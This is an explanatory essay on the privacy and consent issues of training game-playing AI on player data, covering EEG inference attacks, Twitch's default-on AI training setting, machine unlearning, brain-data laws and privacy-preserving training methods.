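In 2012, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed that a cheap EEG headset sold for gaming could leak private information. Twenty-eight people wore an Emotiv headset while items such as bank cards, digits, faces and the names of months flashed on a screen. An item that matters to a person tends to produce a stronger P300, the brain's response to rare events. The researchers ranked the possible answers by the strength of this response. Their first guess at a person's month of birth was right almost 60% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. For the first digit of a PIN, it was right about 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. On average, the recordings reduced uncertainty about each answer by about 15% to 40%.

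That attack required people to watch a series of pictures that might make them suspicious. Mario Frank and colleagues later showed images for 13.3 milliseconds, usually too short for conscious perception, and found that the attack was still feasible. Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington used the idea in a game called *Flappy Whale*, which briefly flashed logos as people played. Game makers can hide such images easily because they control every picture on the screen.

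EEG recorded to detect reactions to a bot's mistakes would also contain players' responses to everything else on the screen, such as an advertisement or a friend's name. The recordings could also identify the players. Maria Ruiz-Blondet and colleagues reported in 2016 that EEG responses to selected words and pictures correctly identified all 50 participants. Doctors use EEG to help diagnose epilepsy, so a recording made to train a bot could contain signs of a condition the player does not know about.

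Brain scans can also reveal who a player is. An fMRI session usually includes a detailed image of the head, from which software can reconstruct the face. In 2019, Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic used face-recognition software to match such images to photographs of 84 volunteers, and it chose the right person for 70 of them. Researchers can remove the face from a scan before sharing it, but the brain activity is also distinctive, and they can't remove its distinctive features without losing what they want to study.

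### Twitch's default setting

On 12 August 2026, Twitch, which Amazon owns, announced a setting labelled "Allow your channel content to train generative AI content models at Amazon". The setting was on for all users, according to 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI*. Citing Twitch's FAQ, DeFelice reports in *Twitch Adds AI Training Opt-Out Setting for Streamers* that it covers live streams and their chat, past broadcasts, clips, highlights, and the text and images on a channel. Twitch gives the example of training speech-to-text models on streamers' voices.

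A streamer who opts out stops less than they might expect:

- Twitch still uses AI for captions, recommendations and chat moderation. Minton said opting out would not make a channel harder to find.
- The choice applies only to future training. It does not undo any that has already happened, as eWeek's *Twitch AI Training Is On by Default* (2026) points out.
- Outsiders can still copy public streams. Minton said he did not know for certain, but thought it reasonable to assume that AI developers train on almost any public content.

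The channel owner's choice determines whether chat messages can be used, so a viewer who has opted out can still have their messages used if they type in the chat of a streamer who hasn't. Twitch counts a stream's chat as part of the channel's content in its FAQ. This explains the rule, but viewers can reliably refuse only by not typing in other people's channels.

The opt-out setting for Twitch streamers covers models that generate text, audio, images or video, according to eWeek, which cites The Verge. A game-playing agent that outputs button presses generates none of these, so opting out may not keep a streamer's play out of the training data for one. A world model such as MIRA generates video, so the setting would presumably apply if Amazon trained one on the same footage. The reports about the setting don't describe Amazon training a game agent on Twitch streams.

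Minton explained the default by saying, "If it was opt in, nobody would opt in." He also said that almost every online service does the same, and that letting people opt out at all was unusual. Two examples from Engadget partly support this: Google trains its own models on YouTube videos without offering an opt-out, and Meta does the same with Facebook and Instagram posts. But YouTube also has a separate setting that lets other companies train on a creator's videos, and it is off by default, according to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*.

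If Minton is right about what people would choose, leaving the setting on isn't evidence that streamers agree. Suppose 1,000 streamers have the setting, 300 hear about it and 200 of those turn it off. The setting stays on for 800 channels, but 700 of those streamers never knew they had a choice, and two-thirds of the 300 who knew refused. Twitch's head of community, Mary Kish, was asked on the livestream why Twitch had not emailed everyone and replied that not everyone reads their emails, according to The Next Web's *Twitch will train Amazon's AI on your streams* (2026). Within hours of the announcement, nearly 14,000 people had supported a post on Twitch's forum asking for an opt-in.

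It is also unclear when the training began. At a 2024 event, Minton answered "Yeah, for sure" when asked whether Amazon trained AI on Twitch content, according to TechSpot's *Twitch finally gives streamers an AI training opt-out* (2026). In August 2026 he said he didn't know what Amazon had used.

Eight days after the announcement, a Connecticut streamer named Warren Pandiscia sued Twitch and Amazon on behalf of a proposed class that FindLaw says probably includes millions of people. *Twitch rewrote its licence terms the day it revealed AI training* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the main argument. The complaint alleges that Twitch's licence to use streamers' content was tied to making money from Twitch's own services until the day Twitch announced the setting, when it extended the licence to the business of its affiliates, which include Amazon. Pandiscia argues that Twitch would not have needed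 the new wording if the old terms had already allowed the training. But companies also reword contracts to clarify existing rights, so the change alone doesn't prove him right.

### What deletion means after training

Medal goes further than Twitch by promising to remove all of a player's past data if they opt out of AI training. It also says it protects privacy by using descriptive action labels instead of raw key presses. This helps because a full record of key presses could include a password or a private message typed during a match. The labels offer weaker protection against identification. The chess network recognised people from their decisions, without data on their hand movements, and Medal's clips may also show a player's name on the screen.

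Medal's announcement does not mention what happens to a model that has already trained on the data. "Removal" could mean three things:

1. The company deletes the recordings.
2. It also leaves them out of all future training.
3. It also retrains or discards any model that learned from them.

Only the third removes the player's influence on an existing agent. That influence can be large if the agent copies one person, as Kemtur and colleagues' clones did. Such a clone could help identify its player after the recordings were gone. In a policy trained on thousands of people, each player's influence is usually tiny, although the policy might still reproduce an unusual tactic that only one person used.

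Retraining from scratch for every withdrawal request would take a lot of computation. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that takes less. A company splits its data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their predictions. When someone withdraws, the company retrains only the network that used that person's data. However, each network learns from only a twentieth of the archive. According to the formula that Yue and colleagues fitted to their clones, this would roughly double the part of the error that more data can reduce (20^0.23 ≈ 2), though combining the networks should recover some of the loss. The saving also disappears if many people leave together. If 100 players withdraw, the chance that any given part is unaffected is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

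Regulators sometimes require companies to discard models. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a settlement with the company formerly called Weight Watchers over an app that had collected data from children without their parents' permission. The company had to delete the data and destroy any algorithms it had built with it. A designer who is careless about consent could therefore lose the finished bot as well as the recordings.

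### Teammates, viewers and children

In a team game, one person's recording includes everyone else in the match. If each of the eight players in a *Bleeding Edge* match has an independent 80% chance of agreeing to AI training, all eight will agree in about 17% of matches (0.8⁸), and a designer who requires unanimous consent would have to discard the rest.

The designer could instead keep every match but train only on the inputs of people who agreed. The others would still appear as characters on screen, with their names hidden and their voices removed. This is a reasonable compromise for teaching a bot to play, but it discards much of the evidence about what makes a good teammate. For example, if a player who refused says "thanks for waiting" to one who agreed, the remark is removed and the data no longer shows that the wait was appreciated.

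Children are harder to protect because an archive may not show which players are children. Twitch requires users to be at least 13, but people can lie about their age. Software could try to estimate age from play or voice, but it would have to analyse everyone's recordings for a sensitive trait to exclude some people. It would also make mistakes. Suppose 10% of players are children and the software is right 80% of the time for both children and adults. In an archive of 1,000 players, it would remove 80 of the 100 children and also 180 adults, perhaps many of whom play or sound young.

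In the United States, federal rules require companies to get a parent's permission before collecting personal data online from children under 13, if the service is aimed at children or the company knows their age. When the FTC revised these rules in 2025, it said that giving a child's data to another company to train AI needs separate permission. The rules don't cover teenagers, who make up a large part of the audience for many games.

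### The law on brain data

By December 2026, at least four US states had laws that specifically protect brain data held by companies. Their definitions differ in ways that matter for the designer.

| State | In force since | What the law covers | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Activity of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, if the company uses it or intends to use it to identify people | The company needs consent |
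| California | January 2025 | Activity of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, but nothing inferred from other kinds of data | People can limit how the company uses it |
| Montana | October 2025 | Activity of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, but not physical effects such as movement or pupil size | The company needs express consent |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Activity of the brain and spinal cord only | The company needs consent |

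EEG recorded to train a bot would count as brain data in California, Montana and Connecticut. In Colorado it might not, because the designer wants to learn what players think of the bot rather than identify them, even though the recordings could identify them. None of the four laws treats button presses or chat messages as brain data, even if software uses them to infer the same annoyance that an EEG decoder is meant to detect, but general privacy laws may still apply to them. Colorado's law mostly applies to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents a year, so it usually wouldn't cover a small studio with a dozen volunteers.

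No US federal law deals specifically with brain data. The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, is still a proposal. It would direct the FTC to study the subject and recommend rules, but would not itself give players new rights. The study would also cover related data that can reveal a person's mental state, such as eye movements and voice. This broader scope suits game recordings better, because most inferences about players' moods would come from data other than brain recordings.

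UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and advises against using the technology on children for anything other than treatment, which seems to rule out having a young player wear a headset to train a bot.

The most concrete ruling comes from Chile, which amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. Guido Girardi, a former senator, had bought a headset from Emotiv, the company whose equipment Martinovic and colleagues tested. He complained that Emotiv kept his brain data for research, and that it kept such data even after users closed their accounts. Emotiv replied that users had accepted its terms and that the data were anonymous. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete Girardi's data, reasoning that research required specific consent. A designer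 who relied on a general licence agreement and deleted players' names would have much the same defence that the court rejected.

### What privacy protection costs

The designer could process recordings on the player's own machine and collect only the results. A 14-electrode headset that takes 128 readings a second produces 1,792 numbers a second, but the designer may need only one number per action, the decoder's estimate of whether the player noticed an error. Sending only that number would keep most other information, such as signs of epilepsy, on the player's computer. The drawback is that nobody can go back to the original signal, so if the designer later finds that the decoder classified surprise as disapproval, a better decoder can't correct the old estimates.

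Federated learning goes further by moving the training to players' machines. Each machine receives a copy of the network, trains it on that player's matches and returns only the changes to the network's weights, which a central server averages. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the method in 2017. The designer could not watch the recordings, so would find it harder to spot cheats, mislabelled buttons or players who had left the game running. The weight changes can also leak training data. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images from the gradients that such systems share. Encryption that reveals only the sum of many players' changes makes reconstruction much harder, but it also makes it harder to notice a player who is deliberately spoiling the network.

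Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single person from a trained model. Training satisfies it if, for any two archives D and D′ that differ only in one player's data, and any set of possible results S,

P(result in S | D) ≤ e^ε · P(result in S | D′) + δ

Here ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, adding a player's matches can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 8, the limit rises to about 3,000 times. Training enforces the limit by capping how much each person can change the network and then adding random noise.

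In 2016, Martín Abadi and colleagues measured how much differentially private training reduced accuracy on a simple task, recognising handwritten digits. Accuracy was 98.3% without protection, 97% with ε = 8, 95% with ε = 2 and 90% with ε = 0.5. The training protected each image individually. A player may contribute millions of frames, and protecting all of them together requires more noise or many more players. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that differentially private training reduced accuracy more for groups with little data. A bot trained this way would learn the common ways of playing and might miss the tastes of the few people who play differently.

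The same idea works for questions to players. Suppose software asks players whether they would keep the bot, and randomly reverses some answers before sending them. With ε = 1, it sends the true answer 73% of the time. The designer can correct the average for the reversals, but needs about 4.7 times as many answers to get the same precision when opinion is evenly split. A popular game could collect that many answers to a simple question, but a study with 20 people in EEG headsets could not.

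The designer could also pay people who agree to a specific use, and tell them in advance what will happen to the model if they withdraw. At the $20 an hour that Baker and colleagues paid their Minecraft contractors, the 9,875 hours of play in the *Bleeding Edge* archive would cost about $197,500. Collecting preferences would cost far less. Paying a hundred people to play with different versions of the bot for five hours each would cost $10,000, and the designer could ask them directly which version they prefer.

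Play recorded from a panel is somewhat less realistic because the members know they are being watched. They may play more politely than usual and answer as they think an AI system ought to be taught. People who volunteer will also differ from those who refuse, a problem shared by any archive that people can leave. But the panel can supply the judgements that the archive lacks, so the designer could use anonymised matches to teach the bot to play and ask only the panel what makes it a good teammate.
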